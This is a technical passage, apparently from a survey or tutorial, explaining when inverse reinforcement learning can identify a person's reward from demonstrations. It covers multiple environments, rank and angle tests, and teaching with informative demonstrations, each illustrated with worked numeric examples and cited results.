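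All three fit the data perfectly. In the first two rows both actions are unpleasant, and going is worse. In the last row both are pleasant, and going is much better. The gap between the Q-values is log 4, or about 1.39, in every row, but the data doesn't show how much of it comes from the immediate rewards and how much from the prospect of another turn on the grass.

In the first row, v is 0 everywhere, so the future is worth nothing to the demonstrator and the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, divided by β. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

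With 20 states and 5 actions, for example, the reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy's five action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies four independent numbers per state, or 80 in total. That leaves 20 numbers free, one value for each state. Adding the same constant to all 20 values only adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless. The remaining 19 degrees of freedom can matter as soon as the environment changes.

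In Kang's 2026 form of the theorem, two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Kang credits the result first to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the version of the model used in economics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, including continuous positions and forces.

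Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann demonstrator leaves the same freedom. The rewards that fit are different, however. If a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 stays 80% of the time, then r(go) = 10 r(stay) − 1.39, and staying forever is the best policy. With the same 80%, the entropy-regularised model gives r(go) = 10 r(stay) + 0.62, and going is best. Unlimited data doesn't help a learner choose between the two models here, because each has rewards that fit the data exactly.

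### Why mistakes are informative

The optimal demonstrator's consistent set has a similar formula. A reward fits an optimal policy if there is some v for which

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − d(s, a)

where d(s, a) is 0 for the observed action and at least 0 for every other. The number d is how much the person would lose by taking that action once and then returning to the best policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, the learner knows the sign of 80 such losses but none of their sizes. A noisily rational demonstrator reveals the sizes. In the entropy-regularised case, (1/β) log(1/π(a | s)) takes the place of d, and the learner can calculate it from how often the person takes each action. So the person's mistakes turn 80 inequalities into 80 equations.

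In the grass-and-hall world, the perfect chooser's behaviour shows only that r(go) is at least 10 times r(stay). The entropy-regularised chooser's behaviour shows that r(go) equals 10 times r(stay) plus 0.62, which narrows the possible rewards from half a plane to a line. The all-zero reward also no longer fits automatically. In this model, the entropy bonus would make a person with no preferences stay 83.5% of the time, and enough data can distinguish that from the chooser's 80%.

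All of this depends on knowing how the demonstrator's mistakes arise. Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner can infer the size of a preference from comparisons if the mistakes are Boltzmann-distributed, but not if they are of many other kinds. The learner also needs to know β, because otherwise it can't determine the overall scale of the reward.

### States the person never reaches

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the person's policy in every state. In practice, it sees actions only in the states the person visits. An entropy-regularised or Boltzmann demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, so it eventually visits every state that can be reached from the start. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited recordings of such a demonstrator leave the same ambiguity about the reward as knowing the policy does, and also leave the rewards in unreachable states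 completely undetermined.

An optimal demonstrator also avoids some places that are within reach, and this limits how high the rewards there can be but not how low. Suppose a trapdoor on the grass leads to a cellar with no way out. Entering earns nothing, and each step inside earns c. A person who could earn 10.62 by going to the hall will ignore the trapdoor if 0.9 × 10c is less than 10.62, or c < 1.18. The recordings are therefore consistent with any value of c below 1.18, however negative.

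A noisily rational demonstrator would reveal c in theory, but may never do so in practice. The entropy-regularised person from the last row of the table uses the trapdoor less than once in ten trillion choices if c is −2, and even less often if c is −20. No one could distinguish these values using a real dataset, but a robot that might fall into the cellar would need the right one to determine how much effort to put into avoiding the fall.

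Missing states also create a problem for the definition of the consistent set. As Lazzati and colleagues note, earlier work assumed that the learner knew the demonstrator's policy in every state and at every time step. When the data leaves out some states, a reward is certain to belong to the set only if it fits whatever the person might have done in them, so it must make every action there equally good. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that only trivial rewards meet this requirement if at least one state is missing at each time step, so the set is no longer a useful target.

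### When one environment is enough

If the learner knows that rewards depend only on the state, it can sometimes recover them from one environment. Every action in a state then has the same immediate reward, so any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. The observed frequencies give the differences in expected next-state value directly:

γ (E[v(s′) | a] − E[v(s′) | b]) = (1/β) log(π(a | s) / π(b | s))

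With 20 states and 5 actions, this gives 80 equations for 20 values. If the equations determine v up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues give an exact test for environments where every action has a certain outcome. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The learner can identify a state-only reward if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Amin and Singh's maze passes the test, because from any square the person can stay or move to a neighbour, which links the two squares. So the learner could identify the reward of square y from an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known β, but not from an optimal demonstrator in the same maze.

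In other environments, different rewards can lead to the same decisions. If a person in a building always alternates between corridors and rooms, adding 0.9 to the reward of every corridor and subtracting 1 from the reward of every room changes no decision when γ = 0.9, since the person can't avoid either. A starting point that the person leaves at once and never sees again could also have any reward without affecting their decisions. If one action leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability, the person's choice shows how B compares with the average of A and C, but not how A compares with C.

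Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, takes this approach. It trains a reward term together with a separate shaping term, which is meant to absorb whatever is specific to the environment. Kang proves that the reward term is correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, all the states are linked, and training reaches its exact optimum. Kang also shows how the guarantee can fail when any of these conditions is missing.

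The assumption that rewards depend only on the state can be wrong. With 80 equations and 20 unknowns, most policies fit no state-only reward, so the error will often show up in the data. The grass-and-hall world has only one equation, so the error can't be detected there. That equation gives the grass a reward of −0.07, when the true rewards on the grass are 1 for staying and 10.62 for going.

A deadline can also resolve the ambiguity, even when rewards depend on the action. On the last step before it, the person has no future rewards to consider, so their choices depend only on the immediate ones. With nothing to gain after the deadline, an entropy-regularised person on the grass at the last step would stay 0.007% of the time if the rewards were 1 and 10.62, 35% of the time if they were 0 and 0.62, and almost always if they were −5 and −49.38. Without a deadline, all three people stay 80%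 of the time. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, prove that a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the learner knows what the final state is worth and the person's actions have varied enough effects on where they spend their time. The reward must also stay the same throughout, and measuring how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches takes many complete runs. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates that if the reward can change from step to step, one number for each state and time step remains undetermined.

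Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In a model of when to replace a bus's engine, that action could be the replacement, if the cost of a new engine is known. One known reward per state supplies the 20 missing equations. On the grass, if going is known to be worth 10.62, a learner can calculate that v(grass) is 12.23 and staying is worth 1. When no such reward is known, researchers use other methods to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares, and *Efficient Reward Identification* assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

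Kang describes fixing one action's reward as a normalisation that does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, but in another environment the arbitrary value can lead the learner to choose the wrong action. Suppose the true rewards are −5 for staying and −49.38 for going, and the learner sets the reward for staying to 0. It then infers a reward of 0.62 for going, which fits the recordings perfectly. When the door starts to stick, the learner keeps trying to go, although staying on the grass would now be better.

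## How demonstrations in several environments determine the reward

Demonstrations in a second environment can supply information that we would otherwise have to assume when normalising the reward. Demonstrations in one environment can't reveal potential shaping, because its effects cancel under that environment's transition probabilities. They usually don't cancel under different probabilities, so if a person acts on the same reward in both environments, their demonstrations reveal more of it.

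### The same person on a slope

Suppose the grass becomes a slope, and the robot slides into the hall even when the person tells it to stay. Each action still earns the same reward as before, but both now lead to the hall. Since the hall has value 0, the Q-value of each action is its immediate reward. With β = 1, the log-odds of the person choosing "stay" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing "stay" to the probability of choosing "go") are r(stay) − r(go).

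The recordings from the level grass gave r(stay) = log 0.8 + 0.1 v(grass) and r(go) = log 0.2 + v(grass), where v(grass) could be any number. Subtracting one from the other gives

log-odds of staying on the slope = log 4 − 0.9 v(grass)

The log-odds were log 4 on the level grass whatever v(grass) was, but on the slope they depend on v(grass). If v(grass) is 0, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, and the person will stay 80% of the time. If v(grass) is 1, the rewards are −0.12 and −0.61, and the person will stay 62% of the time. About 100 choices on the slope would be enough to distinguish these two cases with roughly a 2% chance of error. Under the original rewards of 1 and 10.62, the person would almost never stay, so a handful of choices would be enough to confirm or reject them.

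The learner can calculate the rewards without a list of candidates. If the person stays on the slope a fraction p of the time, then v(grass) = (log 4 − log(p/(1 − p)))/0.9, and the two earlier equations then give the rewards.

This works because the person is noisily rational. An optimal demonstrator with the same rewards would go to the hall in both environments. Their choice on the level grass would show that r(go) is at least 10 times r(stay), and their choice on the slope would show that r(go) is at least r(stay). Rewards of 0 for staying and 5 for going would still fit, as would −5 and 1. The theorems below assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known β. With optimal demonstrators, a learner generally needs more environments, chosen carefully, and still can't learn the scale of the reward.

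### When two environments are different enough

In a single environment, adding w(s) to each reward and subtracting the discounted average of w over the next states is invisible in an entropy-regularised person's behaviour, whatever the function w. For a change to be invisible in two environments at once, there must be functions w and u such that, for every state and action,

w(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

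Constant functions always satisfy this, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy in any environment. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of the two functions is constant. They prove that if two people share a reward and each acts in one of these environments, their policies determine that reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both policies.

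That exception is useful for checking whether the two people want the same thing. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations and only 40 unknowns, so if the people want different things, the equations will usually contradict each other. The grass-and-hall world has too few equations for this check.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write side by side the two tables

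I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities under that action in the two environments. Then stack these pairs for all the actions. In the resulting matrix, each row stands for the reward of one action in one state. Each column stands for the free number of one state in one environment, and lists the changes to the rewards that raising that number by 1 would make invisible there. For the level grass and the slope, the matrix is:

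| Reward | Grass (level) | Hall (level) | Grass (slope) | Hall (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the grass | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Going | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Staying in the hall | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. With n states, 2n minus the rank is the number of independent reward changes that are invisible in both environments. Adding a constant to the reward is always one such change, so the rank is at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. Here n is 2 and the rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2, and v(grass) could still take any value.

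The same test works for a Boltzmann demonstrator, whose behaviour leaves the same changes invisible.

Most pairs of environments with no special structure seem to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, in all 100 trials. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares from two demonstrators whose moves went astray with probabilities of 20% and 40%. One person who adapts as an environment changes over time gives the same information as two people in different environments.

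### Two people with different patience

The second environment can have the same dynamics as the first if the discount factor is different. Someone on the level grass with γ = 0.5 gives less weight to the future. This person stays 80% of the time if the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, 68% if they are −0.12 and −0.61, and 1.3% if they are 1 and 10.62.

Demonstrations under two discount factors aren't always enough to identify the reward. In the equation for invisible changes, subtracting the line for one action from the line for another in the same state cancels w(s) and u(s). The result is that γ₁w − γ₂u must have the same average next-state value under both actions. If only constant functions have this property for every pair of actions, then w must be constant and the reward is identifiable. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is exactly the condition under which one environment reveals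 a reward that depends only on the state. Their grid meets this condition, and they recovered its reward by changing only the discount factor.

Learning from two people with different discount factors is difficult in practice because a learner can often measure how an environment behaves, but it can't directly observe how patient someone is. It would need to know both discount factors, and that the two people have the same reward function.

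### What no number of environments can reveal

Some parts of a reward can't be learned from demonstrations, however many environments the learner sees. Suppose a person dislikes rain, but no one can affect the weather. Subtracting 5 from every reward on rainy days lowers the value of all policies equally, so it never changes a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that, like the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant.

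The learner needs to know how much the person dislikes rain only if its actions can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second condition, for transfer to a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the first two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a third environment if and only if every change to the reward that leaves behavior the same in both of the first two environments also leaves it the same in the third. Equivalently, watching a third demonstrator there would add no information about the reward.

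One test used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Demonstrators under four different wind distributions were enough for a learner to act optimally under a new one, and further demonstrators added nothing. A second test used a standard economic model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and productivity that changes independently of the firm's choices. Demonstrations from two versions of the model gave a rank of 552, while identifying the reward would require 799, so 248 independent changes to the reward could not be detected from the demonstrations. The condition for transfer still held for a third version with far more volatile productivity, which means a learner could act optimally there without knowing the whole reward.

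### Almost identical environments

The rank test assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. The level grass passes the test when the second environment has a door that sticks once in 100 attempts, as does any pair in which the door sticks in only one environment. But these two environments are so similar that people with different rewards behave almost identically in both. With the sticky door, the person would stay 80% of the time if the rewards were −0.22 and −1.61, and 79.95% of the time if they were −0.12 and −0.61. Telling these rewards apart would take nearly 10 million choices, compared with about 100 on the slope.

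Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same point with the earlier example, in which a reward that swaps the good and bad states fits two demonstrators almost perfectly. The two environments pass the rank test as long as the one action that matters has any effect. If that action raises the chance of the bad state by one percentage point, a person in the bad state takes it about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Detecting that difference would take around 200,000 choices. A learner that inferred the reversed reward would lose about 4.81 in discounted value in a third environment, nearly the value of five immediate steps in the good state.

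Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of the solution depends on how well-conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they amplify errors in the measured policies. Rolland and colleagues also recognised that small errors can change a matrix's rank, and gave a safety margin for estimated transition probabilities. It uses the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing rank. If the estimates for each action are within ε of the truth (in spectral norm) and this value exceeds εγ√(2A), where A is the number of actions and γ is the larger discount factor, then the true environments satisfy the rank condition. With 5 actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8ε. Passing this stricter test doesn't show that the learner has enough demonstrations to make use of the rank condition.

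### The angle between two environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. A reward in the grass-and-hall world consists of three numbers, one each for staying on the grass, going to the hall and being in the hall. If we treat rewards that differ by a constant as the same, each reward is a point on a plane. Perfect recordings from one environment narrow the reward to a line. Recordings from a second environment give another line, and the true reward is where the two lines cross.

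With a limited number of demonstrations, each line becomes a strip, and the reward can be anywhere in the overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at right angles, and a long, thin diamond if they are nearly parallel. A reward at one tip of the diamond can fit both sets of demonstrations well and still be far from the true reward.

With more states, the lines become flat spaces of higher dimension, and it takes several principal angles to describe how they are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the two already used, and so on. The first angle is always 0, because both spaces contain the constant change. The angle that matters here is the second, which is above 0 exactly when the pair of environments passes the rank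 test.

Here are the angles between the level grass with a working door and three possible second environments, together with how often the person would stay under each reward:

| Second environment | Rewards −0.22 and −1.61 | Rewards −0.12 and −0.61 | Rewards 1 and 10.62 | Second principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 80% | 62% | 0.007% | 55° |
| Door sticks half the time | 80% | 76% | 36% | 4.6° |
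| Door sticks once in 100 attempts | 80% | 79.95% | 79.4% | 0.05° |

Let θ be the second principal angle, and let ε̂ be the most that either demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour according to the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the regret from acting on the learned reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

The constant σ limits how far apart the rewards can be when behaviour is close, and η limits how much the resulting behaviour can lose when the rewards are close. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large. If η and σ stay the same, the bound is about 130 times as large for the door that sticks half the time as for the slope, and more than a million times as large for the door that rarely sticks.

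The bound is more useful for comparing environments than for calculating how much data to collect. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor exp(2βR/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. The factor grows with β because a more reliable person makes fewer informative mistakes. The guarantee covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't settle how far the constants can be improved.

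Their experiments support the role of the angle. Two demonstrators crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The learned rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the controls switched around.

The same geometry shows when a single environment is enough. A reward learned in one environment transfers to another if the largest principal angle between them is small, but the bound on the error also grows with the square of the distance between the rewards that the learner considers possible. The door that sticks half the time is only 4.6° from the working door, but two pairs of rewards that fit the same recordings of the working door, (1, 10.62) and (−5, −49.38), imply opposite actions when the door sticks. The pairs are about 60 units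 apart, so even a small angle allows a serious error. A learner that could rule out such large rewards in advance would be safer.

Villin and colleagues extend the analysis to larger collections of environments. Their method also selects the environments, and they bound its regret in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but could not be seen in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

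Simulations by Villin and colleagues show how large this second term can be. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and was then tested for its worst regret over 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments differed from one another by about the same amount, a learner that cycled through them had a worst regret of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for one that saw all its demonstrations in a single environment. Copying the policy from one environment gave 0.15, so learning a reward from a single environment did worse than learning no reward. When some training environments were much more alike than others, cycling through them gave 0.20, and so did copying, which suggests that variety helps only if the demonstrations cover the differences that matter.

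### Assumptions in place of a second environment

When there is only one environment, or when several still leave part of the reward undetermined, a learner can add assumptions about the reward itself, such as that it depends only on the state. A more flexible assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues described the firm's reward using output, existing capital and new investment. The learner then had to find three weights instead of 8,000 separate rewards, and two environments determined the weights exactly, not just up to a constant. This works only if the list of features is complete, so a firm that also cared about its reputation would need a fourth feature.

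*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* covers people whose reward can change during a task with a deadline. It assumes that these changes are sparse, meaning that the reward stays the same between most time steps. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline to find the longest final period that a single unchanging reward can explain, then repeats this for the time before that period until it reaches the start. The paper proves that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

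The other assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a small number of features, which the learner doesn't know in advance. A table of the rewards with one column for each time step therefore has low rank. Finding the lowest rank is hard in general, so the paper uses an easier approximation.

Both methods choose the simplest reward that fits, which may not be the true one. If someone's wishes changed twice, a single change might still explain their behavior. Several rewards may also fit the same period equally well, in which case the algorithm picks one of them.

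A learner can also accept that many rewards fit the demonstrations and choose a compromise. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) uses a centroid, a kind of average, of the rewards that fit one demonstrator's behaviour to carry that behaviour over to new environments. This avoids choosing an extreme reward, but the demonstrations still don't show whether the average is close to the true reward.

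Economists usually assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Kang shows that this removes the ambiguity completely, because the person's value function equals the value of always taking that action if the reward at each step were the known reward minus (1/β) times the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses the action. On the grass, this value is 10.62 − log 0.2 = 12.23, the same as before.

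Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a similar assumption and study how best to transfer a reward from one source environment to one target environment. The learner has demonstrations from the source and records of what happens after each action in the target, where the actions need not be an expert's. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together. If the learner instead learned the reward first and then used it to plan in the target, any error left over from the first step would carry over into the target's rewards. Solving the equations together adds a correction to the target's equations, calculated from the leftover source error, that cancels the carried-over error to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

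They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, fixing the reward for giving no treatment. With 2,500 source episodes, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because large errors in the values often left the choice of treatment unchanged. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, which can be wrong if the assumed reward for giving no treatment is wrong. More demonstrations from the source won't correct that error.

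## How few demonstrations can suffice

So far, we have assumed that the learner can watch long enough to learn the person's policy exactly. When demonstrations are limited, it matters which ones the learner sees. A teacher who knows the reward can pick the most informative ones, but a learner watching ordinary behaviour has to wait for them to occur.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner has to find the weights. A person is collecting fruit, where an apple is worth w₁ and a pear is worth w₂. The learner knows that w₂ is at least 0 and that the person always takes a best action. It sees three choices:

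- The person takes an apple rather than nothing, so w₁ ≥ 0.
- The person takes an apple rather than a pear, so w₁ ≥ w₂.
- The person takes an apple rather than two pears, so w₁ ≥ 2w₂.

Because pears are never bad, anyone who prefers an apple to two pears must also like it at least as much as one pear or nothing. Choosing an apple over two pears therefore gives as much information as all three demonstrations. If w₁ can be anything from −1 to 1 and w₂ anything from 0 to 1, the three choices in the order above leave a half, a quarter and then an eighth of the possible weights, while the choice of an apple over two pears leaves an eighth by itself.

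As before, each choice gives an inequality that cuts the space of possible weights in two. The side that remains is called a half-space. In a task with many steps, the learner compares the totals that follow from each action. Let μ(s, a) list the discounted amount of each feature that the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Choosing a when b was available shows that

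w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. The consistent set is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives an example with two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the cell to its right is grey, and the rest are white. From the bottom middle cell, a person can reach the exit in two steps through either a grey or a white cell. If they choose white, the learner learns that grey is no better than white. From the top right cell, the route through grey takes two steps and the route around it takes four. A person who takes the longer route must dislike grey a lot. With γ = 0.9, the weight of grey must be at most 2.539 times the weight of white, and both are negative or zero. The demonstration from the top right cell alone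 gives the learner every constraint that the person's whole policy implies.

Suppose white is really worth −1 and grey −3. A learner that saw only the demonstration from the bottom middle could infer −1 and −1.5. Starting from the top right, it would then cut through the grey cell, with a regret of 0.41.

### Finding a small teaching set

Brown and Niekum turn the search for a small set of demonstrations into a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. The items are the half-spaces that the learner needs, and each demonstration covers some of them. Their algorithm has five steps:

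1. Compute the best policy for the true reward, and the expected feature totals after each action.
2. Write down one half-space for every comparison between a best action and an alternative, in every state.
3. Remove each half-space that the others already imply, using linear programming.
4. Generate a candidate demonstration from each possible starting state, and list which of the remaining half-spaces it reveals.
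5. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

The algorithm always finishes, and the demonstrations it picks narrow the set of possible rewards exactly as much as the full policy would. Brown and Niekum prove that a learner then has zero regret if it picks any remaining reward that isn't the same in every state. This result assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and it applies only to the environment where the demonstrations were given.

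They also state that the greedy choice in the last step is within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. That factor normally applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed, so ten picked greedily would reveal at least 63% as many half-spaces as the best ten. A different standard bound applies to the number of demonstrations needed to reveal every half-space. The greedy set is at most about 1 + log m times as large as the smallest one, where m is the number of half-spaces. With 20 half-spaces, it could be up to about four times as large.

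*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations is NP-hard for a learner that copies actions using a linear scoring rule, so no known fast method always finds it. The paper gives a fast method whose sets are within a factor of log(A − 1) of the smallest, where A is the number of actions.

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) describes an earlier method that measures the learner's uncertainty by volume. It draws random weights, counts how many still fit the demonstrations, and adds whichever demonstration rules out the most. The 63% guarantee does apply here, to the volume ruled out by a given number of demonstrations. In four navigation tasks, a learner shown demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many as a learner taught by this method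 to do equally well in two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

But volume can be misleading. Suppose there are three fruits, and the person shows that one apple is as good as two pears by choosing each once. The weights that still fit form a flat slice with no volume, so the method stops, even though the learner knows nothing about the third fruit. Volumes are also hard to estimate when there are many features.

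Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single choice in a single state.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average number | States where the learner acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volume, with 10 million random weights | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| By set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
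| By set cover, keeping redundant half-spaces | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

Random choices led to about 15 times as many wrong actions as the set-cover choices, with almost the same number of demonstrations. The volume method used fewer demonstrations because it stopped too early.

A learner can't run any of these algorithms, because they need the true reward. Brown and Niekum use theirs as a benchmark for learners that ask questions. If a teacher who knows the true reward needs 17 demonstrations, a learner that has to search for the right questions is unlikely to need fewer.

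### Do people choose informative demonstrations?

Cakmak and Lopes also tested whether untrained people could choose informative demonstrations. They recruited 80 people online and gave each person one of the four navigation tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square, and the software drew the best path from there, so they couldn't make mistakes in the task itself. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also given general advice to show the robot all types of terrain and to start where several routes are good options.

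| Task | Optimal teachers without the tip | Optimal teachers with the tip | Weights still possible without the tip | Weights still possible with the tip | Weights still possible after the algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrain costs the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark squares cost ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equally good targets | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
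| One target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of the 40 people without the tip chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who received it. The reduction in uncertainty was statistically significant only for the task with penalized dark squares, which isn't surprising with ten people per group. The best starting points were those where two routes were almost equally good, because a close decision tightly limits the weights. A common mistake was to assume that the longest path must be the most informative.

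People do better when they can change the path as well as the starting point. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to cross a grid of coloured tiles for points, and others to do so while showing a partner which colours were safe. Safe tiles were worth 0 points and dangerous ones −2. Those showing a partner visited more kinds of safe tile and often went back and forth over them. They returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They didn't earn significantly fewer points, because stepping on safe tiles lost them none.

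### When the best lesson is not the best work

Teaching can also mean giving up some reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

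In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better. A person who cared only about their own two items would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will do the same on a larger scale:

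| Person makes | Reward from the person's items | Robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is the best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who was just doing the task well would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

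Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger navigation task with 500 random rewards. The robot assumed that the demonstrator was simply doing the task. A demonstrator who did so went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited other good spots, which significantly lowered the robot's regret. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the demonstrator was moderately reliable. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed near-perfect behaviour, too many rewards could explain the same path.

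Choosing the best demonstrations takes effort, though. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. A simulated teacher can choose the demonstrations perfectly, but most people in Cakmak and Lopes's study could not.

### When the learner misreads the teaching

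If a person walks back and forth over a tile to show that it is safe, a learner that takes this for ordinary behaviour may conclude that the person finds the tile rewarding. With γ = 0.9, a learner that assigned a reward of more than 1 to each step on the tile would stay there forever rather than enter a goal worth 10 at its next step, so the demonstration would have taught it never to finish the task. This is a serious objection to teaching by demonstration, because most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task.

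A robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on a lawn. When the lawn is allowed, an ordinary person walks on it half the time, while a teacher always does, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the lawn is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone keep to the pavement. If it assumes ordinary behaviour, it will put the chance that the lawn is allowed at one third. If it assumes teaching, it will conclude that the lawn is forbidden, which will be wrong if an ordinary person just happened to take the pavement when the lawn was allowed.

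Milli and Dragan prove that assuming ordinary behaviour is the safer mistake in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. A robot that correctly assumes teaching does at least as well with a teacher as a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour, because it is responding in the best way to what the teacher does.
2. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher chose the lesson to help exactly this robot.
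3. With an ordinary person, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because its assumption is correct.

So misreading a teacher is never worse than misreading an ordinary person. The second step answers the objection, but only if the teacher correctly predicts how the robot will interpret the lesson. Someone who walks in circles on a tile, wrongly expecting the robot to take the hint, could still do harm. In the paperclip example, the misreading is harmless. If the teacher makes one of each, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour would infer that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but it would still make 50 of each.

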